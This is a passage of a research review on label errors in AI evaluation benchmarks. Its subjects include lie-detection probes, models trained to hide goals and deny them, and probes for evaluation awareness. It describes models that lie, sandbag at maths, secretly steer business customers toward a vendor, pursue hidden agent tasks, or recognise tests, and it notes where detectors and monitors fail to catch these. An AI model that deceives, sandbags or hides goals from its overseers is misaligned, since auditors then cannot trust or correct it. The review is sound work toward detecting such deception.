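MASK does not check whether a model intends to deceive. Ren and colleagues instead wrote scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone. In one, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured the President that everything was secure. It also described its own upright posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label this response a lie, but a model writing fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone.

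Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models rated most MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of the person behind a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher. The questions themselves could have led the models to treat the prompts as artificial, so the answers don't establish how Gemini interpreted the scenario while playing the agent.

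MASK can also miss deception, because it checks only one fact per example. In another scenario, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know. One model admitted that they knew, but invented reassuring details, such as that the rodents kept well away from the sanctuary. MASK counts this as honest because the model told the truth about what the staff knew. Smith and colleagues accept that such errors matter less when researchers use MASK for its original purpose of comparing how often different models lie.

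### Prompts that change what a model believes

MASK assumes that a belief the model expresses under neutral questioning persists when the model is pressured. Smith and colleagues tested a similar assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Under ordinary questioning, Gemini continued to identify as Qwen, and only strong contrary evidence or very contrived prompts changed its answer. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore not have been a lie, even though Gemini normally identifies itself correctly.

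Gemini dropped the characters in MASK much more readily, almost always doing so when told "You can stop roleplaying now". It did the same with the Qwen identity if it had originally been told to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues infer that the plain instruction, without "pretend", had changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its claim to be Qwen a sincere mistake.

They considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its instructions, and rejected this because an instruction to "pretend" should then have worked equally well. That argument isn't decisive, because an instruction to pretend arguably stops applying when the user ends the role-play, while an instruction to be Qwen doesn't. Either way, the label "lie" would rest on a guess about what Gemini believed.

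### Why it is hard to establish a belief

Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. People can often work out an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants. If a hungry dog walks past a cupboard full of food, it probably doesn't know the food is there. Nobody knows with similar confidence what a language model wants, if anything, and its beliefs shift with the prompt. In a plain conversation, it also takes no actions apart from its words that could reveal its beliefs.

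In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried to read beliefs directly from a language model's activations by training probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of the training data. On negated versions of these facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

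The model in these experiments, LLaMA 30b, is old, and better training data would probably help with negation, as Levinstein and Herrmann expected. But they also make an argument that doesn't depend on the model. A probe learns to predict labels, and people can reliably label only statements whose truth is fairly settled. Among those statements, "true" almost coincides with "true and commonly believed" and with "accepted by the scientific community". Separating these properties requires statements that are true but disputed or little known, and those are the hardest to label.

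Training without labels doesn't solve the problem. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement x and its negation add up to 1. Truth has this property, but so do many other things. Let P mean that x is commonly believed. Then

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1,

so a probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would be just as coherent. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, probes trained this way met the requirement almost perfectly but classified only 50% to 57% of statements correctly. Most had simply learned which sentences contained a negation.

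Even an accurate probe might not report the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are excellent and derive entirely from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them and wouldn't trade on them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it could be mistaken. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, later proposed conditions for calling a representation belief-like. They consider whether models have beliefs a largely empirical question, and they don't rule it out because keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text.

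### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds and found each useful but incomplete.

Researchers could label known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. These are much easier to produce, but a model can also state one by reflex or in a story, and a prompt may have changed what it believes. Fiction is especially hard to label because, if a model knows that it is playing a character, one could argue that all its statements are false, even when the character tells the truth, or that fiction isn't false at all.

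Labels could also come from a model's written reasoning. If a model writes down a plan to deceive, there is little doubt about the label. Smith and colleagues think this method is sound for current models, which struggle to deceive in complicated ways without writing out the steps. But any deception that doesn't appear in the reasoning would be labelled "honest", and the benchmark then couldn't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of text about deceiving.

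Specially trained models seemed promising because the researcher would choose the belief. But ordinary fine-tuning mostly shapes what a model does and may produce only a reflex. Training on many documents that treat an invented fact as true can implant the belief but sometimes fails, particularly if the fact is implausible. To find out whether the model holds the belief, researchers have to question it as they would any other model. If they have also trained it to deny the fact, direct questions no longer help, and they need some other behaviour that depends on the belief.

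Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about naturally occurring cases, especially those involving agents that use software tools, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. But natural cases have many possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

The last workaround is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises to strategic deception. It might, but nobody can check without trustworthy examples of such deception. Results on simpler transfers are also discouraging. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned lie detectors on lies that open models had produced themselves. On new kinds of cases, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lies.

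### Checking belief before labelling a lie

Several groups have nevertheless studied known falsehoods by first trying to establish what the model believes. Liars' Bench, a 2025 dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues, defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives the labelling rule for the replies it uses: the model was instructed to deceive, and it gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. This rule improves on labelling by the instruction alone, because it excludes honest mistakes and cases where the model ignored the instruction. However, it still infers the model's belief from a different conversation.

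In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the contrary in the same conversation. They reviewed seven families of openly available models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For example, a model trained to deny knowing the user's gender may have no belief about it.

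Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own from two versions of Qwen. For each, they wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour and how to deny it, and collected the base model's answers to about 2,000 questions under those instructions. After another model made small corrections to the answers, they fine-tuned the base model on them without the instructions. The finished models discuss the hidden behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their replies. Cooney and colleagues discarded any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

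The models might only have been reciting that reasoning, so Cooney and colleagues also set tasks in which the belief mattered indirectly. They asked models trained to assume the user is female or male to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, where the verb form reveals the speaker's gender. On such tasks, the older Qwen version acted on its trained assumption 60% of the time and the newer one 78%, compared with 49% for a similar Liars' Bench model. Models trained to do badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

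Cooney and colleagues compared detectors' performance on these models and on models that had only been prompted to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it labels honest, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
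| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy is near chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and that threshold evidently worked poorly on the new models, which explains some of the collapse.

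An LLM judge that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is partly an artefact, because they had used the reasoning to select the lies. Any benchmark that has to prove a model believes the opposite of what it says faces the same difficulty, since that proof is already a form of lie detection. It can contain only lies that at least one method has detected.

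### Ten neutral answers out of ten

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, also set intent aside and label "knowing falsehoods". They count a model as believing something on any of three grounds: clear evidence in the conversation, its answers under neutral questioning, or training in which it could have done well only by learning the fact. Their training data, 163,016 transcripts called FIBS, relies on evidence in the conversation, so the label doesn't depend on which model they probe. They then test the probes on cases where the transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether the model is lying.

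In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues ask a model each multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and keep the question only if the model gives the same letter every time. They then add a hint, in the form of an answer key, that favours a different letter. They repeat the hinted prompt up to 16 times to get one answer that follows the hint and one that doesn't. Because both answers come from the same prompt, a probe can't use the prompt's wording to distinguish them.

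The filter is good at removing guesses. A model choosing at random among four options would pass about four times in a million. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time would pass 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so some weaker beliefs get through. A more serious problem is that the hint may change the model's belief, because an answer key is also evidence. If the model switches answers because its belief changed, the new answer isn't a lie.

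Hollinsworth and colleagues partly deal with this through the follow-up question, which asks whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. They compare the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". "Yes" is false if the key changed the answer, whatever the model now believes. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, their most flexible probe scored close to the maximum AUROC, but so did a simple comparison of the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no".

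Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on seven types of model from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. On five of the eight, AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with a belief about the user's gender, and only 0.63 for the one that does badly at maths on purpose. They suggest that this last model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it, in which case the labels would be wrong and the probe right.

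Cronbach and Meehl demanded new data for this kind of reinterpretation, and Hollinsworth and colleagues supplied some. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, AUROC rose to 0.93. But the example may have given the model a new belief or only prompted it to recall an existing one. The maths model's reasoning in Cooney and colleagues' tests suggests that it did hold the belief, at least while solving problems.

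### Whether known falsehoods are the right target

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several, even if they respond to misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

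Known falsehoods are useful for pursuing the weak hope. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. The best probe distinguished steps after the hidden task began from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. The agents were following instructions, so this probably wasn't strategic deception, but a user would still want to know about the hidden task.

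The strong hope is much further off, and even a perfect detector of known falsehoods might not fulfil it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behave normally with free users. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Perhaps the model does not believe it has this goal when it talks to free users, so its denial is sincere. An auditor who tested only the free version would still miss the goal.

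A speaker can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of Bronston, a witness. When an examiner asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but didn't mention his own. Berger trained probes on true and false statements and tested them on three small models. The probes flagged 79% to 84% of lies but only 47% to 57% of misleading truths, along with 18% to 28% of honest answers. Training the probes on statements within a dialogue raised detection of misleading truths to between 64% and 83%.

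Berger takes this as evidence against Smith and colleagues' suggestion that detecting known falsehoods would catch all strategic deception. Their suggestion is more defensible if the overseer can ask follow-up questions. The questioner could have asked Bronston directly about personal accounts, and he would then have had to admit to them, lie or refuse to answer. Follow-up questions help only if the overseer thinks of the right ones.

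Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. In a game that rewards well-timed lies, two equally skilled players should each win about half the time. If one player gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector is providing useful information. The detector could still be relying on a surface cue. In Werewolf, where some players are secretly werewolves, it could do well by identifying them, since they have the most reason to lie. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether the advantage carries over to related games.

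## Do label errors change which method wins?

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 examples, and every label copies a surface cue that matches the intended property in 900 of them. Method A detects the property with 95% accuracy, and its errors are independent of the cue. Method B detects only the cue, with 100% accuracy.

| Accuracy measured against | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label | 86% | 100% |
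| The property | 95% | 90% |

A matches the label when both are right about the property (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), which adds up to 86%. The benchmark therefore ranks the worse method first. A perfect detector of the property would score only 90%.

B would still win even if it detected the cue with only 87% accuracy. If its mistakes were random too, it would score 87% on the benchmark but be right about the property in just under 80% of cases. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

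Random label errors preserve the expected ranking of methods because they pull every method's score towards chance by the same rule. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that this no longer holds when the errors correlate with a method's scores. They study uncertainty methods, which try to flag wrong answers by measuring how unsure the model was. A method's AUROC comes out too high if the method tends to be confident about answers that the labels wrongly count as correct, and too low if it tends to be unsure about them. The shift differs between methods, so their ranking can change.

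For label errors to correlate with a method's scores, something in the question or answer must both mislead the labelling rule and influence the method. Answer length is the obvious candidate. One common uncertainty method multiplies together the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer gets 0.59 and a 20-token answer gets 0.12, so longer answers look less certain. ROUGE-L also gives long answers lower scores, so the method and the labels will agree about long answers whether or not those answers are true.

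### Hallucination detectors under two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* measured the effect of label errors by scoring each hallucination detector twice on the same answers, once against ROUGE-L labels and once against labels from GPT-4o mini acting as a judge. The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which were asked to answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets as briefly as possible.

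Perplexity, the simplest of the six detectors, measures how low a probability the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. Length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy use ten sampled answers to the same question, and semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet measure how spread out the model's activations are. The table gives mean AUROC over the three datasets for these detectors and for answer length, used as a seventh.

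| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
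| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Under ROUGE-L, answer length beat all six real detectors on both models. The ranking of the real detectors also depended on the labels. On Llama, eRank fell from first to fourth and semantic entropy rose from third to first. On Mistral, semantic entropy overtook EigenScore.

The researchers adapted eRank themselves as a new way to detect hallucinations. On one dataset of Mistral answers, it scored 0.925 with ROUGE-L labels, which would have looked like an advance, but only 0.678 with the judge's labels. They present this as a negative result and a warning that bad labels can mislead method developers.

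The paper's largest headline drop, 45.9%, is for perplexity on one dataset of Mistral answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the fall divided by the lower score, and dividing by the original score gives 31%. Neither figure is very informative, because chance level is an AUROC of 0.5, not zero. Measured from chance, perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

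Three of the six detectors scored higher on Llama with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L's, so the paper's conclusion that overlap metrics systematically overestimate performance is too broad. In the full results, none of the AUROCs for individual datasets is below 0.5, which is odd because several detectors are close to useless and should sometimes fall below it by chance. The researchers may have reversed a detector's scores wherever that raised the AUROC, in which case some of the changes between labels are larger than they look.

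Much of the disagreement between the labels seems to come from wordy answers. On a dataset of real Google searches, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct and the judge marked 39.0%. Adding five example questions with short answers to the prompt brought these figures closer together, to 20.9% and 35.8%, and shrank EigenScore's average drop on Mistral from 0.161 to 0.066.

Length remained useful under the judge, still beating four of the six detectors on Mistral. By contrast, when Santilli and colleagues compared eight methods on four datasets, length was competitive under word-overlap labels but came last under LLM judges. They had asked the models for a single brief sentence, which probably left less variation in length for a detector to use. Whether length is a legitimate sign of hallucination may therefore depend on small details such as the answer length requested in the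 prompt.

### Errors in the judge's labels

A judge improves the labels only if it applies the intended definition of hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two definitions that benchmarks often mix up. An answer fails on *reference faithfulness* if it includes anything the reference answer doesn't support. It fails on *factual correctness* only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, which lies on the Seine" is unfaithful but factually correct.

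Valjakka and colleagues hand-labelled 900 answers for factual correctness and compared their labels with those of seven LLM judges. When the prompt asked about faithfulness, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers as hallucinations. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, it flagged 40 of them but missed 17 of the 153 real hallucinations.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 28 of the same answers under the faithfulness prompt and 24 under the other. Both were frontier models, so the gap probably reflects how they interpret an ambiguous instruction more than how capable they are.

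The judges' errors were linked to extra material in the answers. When Valjakka and colleagues removed that material, the false alarm rate under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A detector that responds to elaboration would benefit from such labels much as it does from ROUGE-L.

The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* is probably less prone to this, because its prompt includes a correct answer that adds details to the reference. But people still rejected about a quarter of its hallucination labels in a check that deliberately included hard cases. The judge also counts refusals as hallucinations. When Llama's prompt included example answers, it refused 924 of the 4,150 questions in one dataset, so this rule determined over a fifth of the labels.

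Language-model judges can also favour detectors that resemble them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that detectors built from language models looked better than they were when a language model supplied the labels. Randomly flipped labels made detectors look worse than they were. A benchmark that replaces ROUGE-L with a language-model judge may therefore swap a bias towards length for a bias towards detectors built from language models.

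Sometimes two sets of labels rank methods differently, and nobody knows which ranking is right. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two uncertainty methods, LogTokU and Self-Certainty, on hospital records. LogTokU wins by 0.586 to 0.525 with labels from an LLM judge, but loses by 0.440 to 0.512 with labels from BEM, a smaller model trained to decide whether two answers match. There are no human labels for the full set of predictions, so the higher scores under the judge don't show that the judge's labels are correct.

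*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that researchers can improve a favoured method's chance of finishing in the top three by choosing a labelling rule that suits it. Choosing the rule before seeing any results prevents this, though the rule may still be a bad one.

### Did bad descriptions make SAEs lose?

Label errors helped some methods in the hallucination benchmarks, but they may have hurt SAEs in AXBENCH. Wu and colleagues tested each SAE feature on the concept in its description, so a wrong description meant testing for the wrong concept. If a feature described as "royalty" actually makes the model write about horses, steering with it could work perfectly and still score zero for the concept. Methods that learn from texts about royalty don't have this problem, so the errors affect only SAEs.

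Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the poor results for SAEs were partly due to poor descriptions. But one of their experiments suggests that better matching wouldn't be enough. Using labelled texts to pick features greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried again with labels from people. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". Their procedure for Gemma 2 9B has four steps:

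1. For each SAE feature, calculate the share of tokens in each post on which the feature is active.
2. Treat the feature as a detector that fires when this share exceeds a threshold, and compare its output with each tag. The measure is a version of the F1 score, adjusted so that rare and common tags are comparable.
3. Discard tags with too few posts, and features that score poorly on a separate test of whether they are likely to steer the output.
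4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

Jørgensen and Hansen considered the errors in tags, which are also heuristic labels. Missing tags should be much more common than false ones. Someone asking about PhD applications may mention Europe without adding a "Europe" tag, but few people tag a post about baseball with "Formula 1". They set the score to favour high thresholds, so a feature must be active through more of the post to count as a match. This reduces the influence of topics mentioned only in passing.

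On several forums, steering with these features scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. Their scores on this model were about 0.6 for LoRA, 0.14 to 0.19 for SAE features and 1.07 for prompting. Prompting still scored higher after the relabelling.

The labels may not account for all of the improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen also changed how they selected features and how they steered. They say that AXBENCH used one steering strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. The actual differences in steering are smaller. Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 instructions instead of five to choose each strength, and they set the feature's activation to a fixed value instead of adding to the model's activations.

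These changes probably don't explain much. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features, using the original descriptions from Neuronpedia, the website Wu and colleagues had used. The scores were largely consistent with the old ones. Using sparser SAEs also made little difference, and dropping the test of steering ability in step 3 had only a modest effect.

When Jørgensen and Hansen gave both groups of features their Neuronpedia descriptions, the features selected by their procedure steered better than random ones. Part of the gain therefore came from choosing features that correspond to a clear topic, and would have appeared without new labels.

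The concept ratings are the best evidence of whether the labels are correct. A steered response gets from 0 to 2 points each for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes it zero. For example, when Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The response got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall even though the feature's label was plainly right.

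Simple tags such as "baseball" are also easier targets than many Neuronpedia descriptions, and prompting improved with them too. But steering mostly caught up with prompting on the concept rating. Easier targets alone should have helped both methods similarly, so this suggests that the new labels describe the features' effects more accurately. The argument is weaker if prompting was already near the maximum rating of 2 and had little room to improve. A more direct test would keep the same features and instructions and change only the labels.

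The comparison with LoRA is less convincing because LoRA was scored on the original AXBENCH concepts, while the SAE features were scored on the easier tags. LoRA might also have improved on those tags, as prompting did. The relabelling shows that AXBENCH underestimated what SAE features can do, but not that they match LoRA on equal terms. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs, so the result may not extend far beyond Gemma.

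Jørgensen and Hansen's new scores still depend on an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which made some questionable decisions. With a "Spain" feature turned up, the model wrote a code example containing Spanish text, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. They count this as a mistake, although Spanish is arguably not the same concept as Spain. In a small trial, students rated some aspects of the responses more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method.

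Other methods have since overtaken prompting on AXBENCH. *METASTEER* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains small additions to the model's attention weights and reports 1.52 on Gemma 2 9B, against 1.24 for prompting in its own tests. The method learned from concept data that Wu and colleagues released with the benchmark, generated in the same way as the original examples. The test concepts were new, but the method could still have learned what counts as a good expression of a concept in this kind of data. That is less likely to explain the whole gain, because the method usually did well on two other text benchmarks too.

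### A drone benchmark with two versions of the truth

Labels can be numbers as well as categories. Su and Zhang audited AeroIntent, a set of simulated drone videos from which a classifier has to identify the drone's mission, such as reconnaissance or strike. They asked whether features of the video reveal the drone's radial velocity, its speed towards or away from the observer.

One measurement of this velocity came from the simulator's flight data, and the other was reconstructed from the drone's position in each frame, the estimated depth and the camera's settings. With three videos excluded for extreme reconstructed values, the two measurements correlated at only 0.350 across 154 videos. For 7 of 20 flight programs they had opposite signs, meaning that one showed the drone approaching while the other showed it moving away. Chance alone would produce agreement on about half the programs,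 and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.29.

It would be natural to treat the reconstruction as the true velocity plus some noise. If the noise were independent of everything else, the effect on a correlation would be easy to predict. For any fixed set of predictions,

correlation with the noisy target = correlation with the true target × 0.350.

Su and Zhang trained one linear readout to predict the simulator's velocity and another to predict the reconstruction, then tested both on flight programs left out of training. The correlations were −0.064 for the simulator's velocity and −0.269 for the reconstruction. Given the first correlation, the formula predicts about −0.022 for the second, so the measured value was about twelve times the predicted size. The formula doesn't strictly apply to two separately trained readouts, but the comparison shows how far the results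 are from what simple noise would produce.

The errors themselves are better evidence against simple noise. The simulator's velocities stay between about −4 and +4 metres per second, while the reconstructed velocities span a range of 115.5 metres per second. In one program, the simulator gives +0.5 and the reconstruction gives −29.5.

The failures are also spread unevenly across aircraft and payloads. The three most extreme values come from two of the three types of aircraft, and most of the videos with no usable reconstruction come from a single combination of aircraft and payload. The type of aircraft is visible in the video, so a readout could learn to predict the reconstruction's errors without learning anything about velocity. Aircraft type would then be a shared cue, like answer length in the hallucination benchmarks.

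Su and Zhang go further and treat the difference between the two readouts as direct evidence that the reconstruction measures something else. Their statistics don't support this. The difference is −0.205, with a bootstrap interval from −0.534 to +0.524 and a p-value of 0.636. Including the three excluded videos reverses its sign, to +0.067.

The uncertainty is so large because the videos aren't independent. The full dataset has 176 of them, but they show only 22 flight programs, each with eight combinations of aircraft and payload. Velocities within a program are similar, with an intraclass correlation of 0.680. The effective sample size is therefore about

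176 / (1 + 7 × 0.680) ≈ 31.

Su and Zhang estimate that their test would reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.443, or 0.599 after correcting for the number of readouts they tried. Both observed correlations are well below both thresholds. They are also negative, so neither readout could predict velocity in unfamiliar programs, and ranking them makes little sense.

The audit contains a clear reversal, caused by how the videos were split between training and testing rather than by wrong labels. Each flight program has a single mission, so a classifier can identify the mission by recognising the program. When the test videos came from programs that also appeared in training, a classifier that used the drone's path across the frame was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 84.7% for one that used general image features. When Su and Zhang held out whole programs, the path classifier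 fell to 40.8% and the image classifier to 64.8%.

This gap is much better supported than the difference between the velocity readouts. Resampling whole programs gives an interval of roughly 5 to 45 percentage points for the image classifier's lead. But the new winner's features ignore the order of the frames, so it can't have been following the drone's motion over time either.

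## Does a high probe score show that the labelled property was found?

Su and Zhang's path classifier scored 94.3% largely by recognising flight programs it had already seen. Probes can also succeed for uninteresting reasons, and one early worry was memorisation. A flexible enough probe might learn a task on its own, using the network's activations only to identify each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag from the same set of 45, so "the" might always be tagged as a plural noun. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising them.

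A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's score on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but gets only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

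Control tasks can't show whether a probe relies on a surface cue that correlates with the real label. Suppose a probe is trained to separate 500 test questions from 500 ordinary requests, and every test question is multiple-choice. If a researcher shuffles the labels as a control, about half the multiple-choice prompts get the label "request". Neither format nor purpose now predicts the label, so accuracy on new examples falls to about 50%, whether the original probe had learned to recognise tests or lettered options.

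### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

This example resembles how researchers study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They often train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages. These prompts differ in both context (whether they test the model or ask for help) and format (a rigid benchmark template or free-form text). Devbunova (2026) separated these two differences in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

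Devbunova took benchmark questions from the tests MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and ordinary requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. To get requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The free-form evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a reasoning test.

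The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the original requests, so a probe could have relied on length. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew an equal number of requests from each band, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind.

The probes were logistic regressions on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the prompt. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests. The paired probe was trained on 80% of the pooled data from all four groups, with the rest held back for testing. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at one layer. Other layers gave similar results.

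| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified nearly all the rewritten requests as evaluation. Formal language doesn't explain this, because the probe flagged almost none of the requests that DeepSeek had rewritten in an academic tone without a template. DeepSeek had also filled in answers to some of the multiple-choice rewrites, which made the effect look smaller. The probe flagged only 55% to 70% of these rewrites before Devbunova removed the answers.

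Devbunova concludes that standard probes mostly track benchmark format. That is convincing if "evaluation" refers to where a prompt came from, but evaluation awareness is about what the model recognises. A model that receives a user's request as a question with four lettered options has good reason to think it is being tested. The probe might then be correctly detecting the model's mistaken belief that the request is a test.

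There is some evidence for this. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify Devbunova's prompts. The same version of Llama scored above 0.9 on the benchmark questions but near zero on the rewritten requests, so it apparently took nearly all of those requests for tests. Devbunova's labels record only each prompt's origin, so they can't distinguish a probe that detects format from one that detects a belief the model bases on format.

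### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova interprets the fall from 94.5% to 7.2% as a sign that the paired probe learned the underlying concept. The probe could instead have learned to recognise the datasets. Each of the four groups of prompts has its own source or was produced in its own way, and the test prompts come from the same four groups as the training prompts. A probe that could tell DeepSeek's rewrites from original benchmark questions, and MuTual's lines from ShareGPT's requests, would get much the same results.

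If four groups form tight clusters whose centres don't all lie in one plane, a linear probe can separate any two of them from the other two. A useful control would therefore train the probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and ordinary requests on one side and MuTual lines and rewritten requests on the other. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the original result would be poor evidence that the probe had learned about context.

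The MuTual lines are the weakest part of the design. Devbunova took only the first turn of each dialogue, and calls this an approximation. A single remark from a conversation contains little to suggest a test, so the standard probe's 0% may be correct. The lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the benchmark questions and the original requests.

Results on new datasets add to the doubt. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, and both probes classified every prompt as deployment. If the paired probe tracks whether Llama recognises tests, it is hard to see why Llama would recognise every stray line of MuTual dialogue as a test but none of these prompts, even if harmful requests look like real ones.

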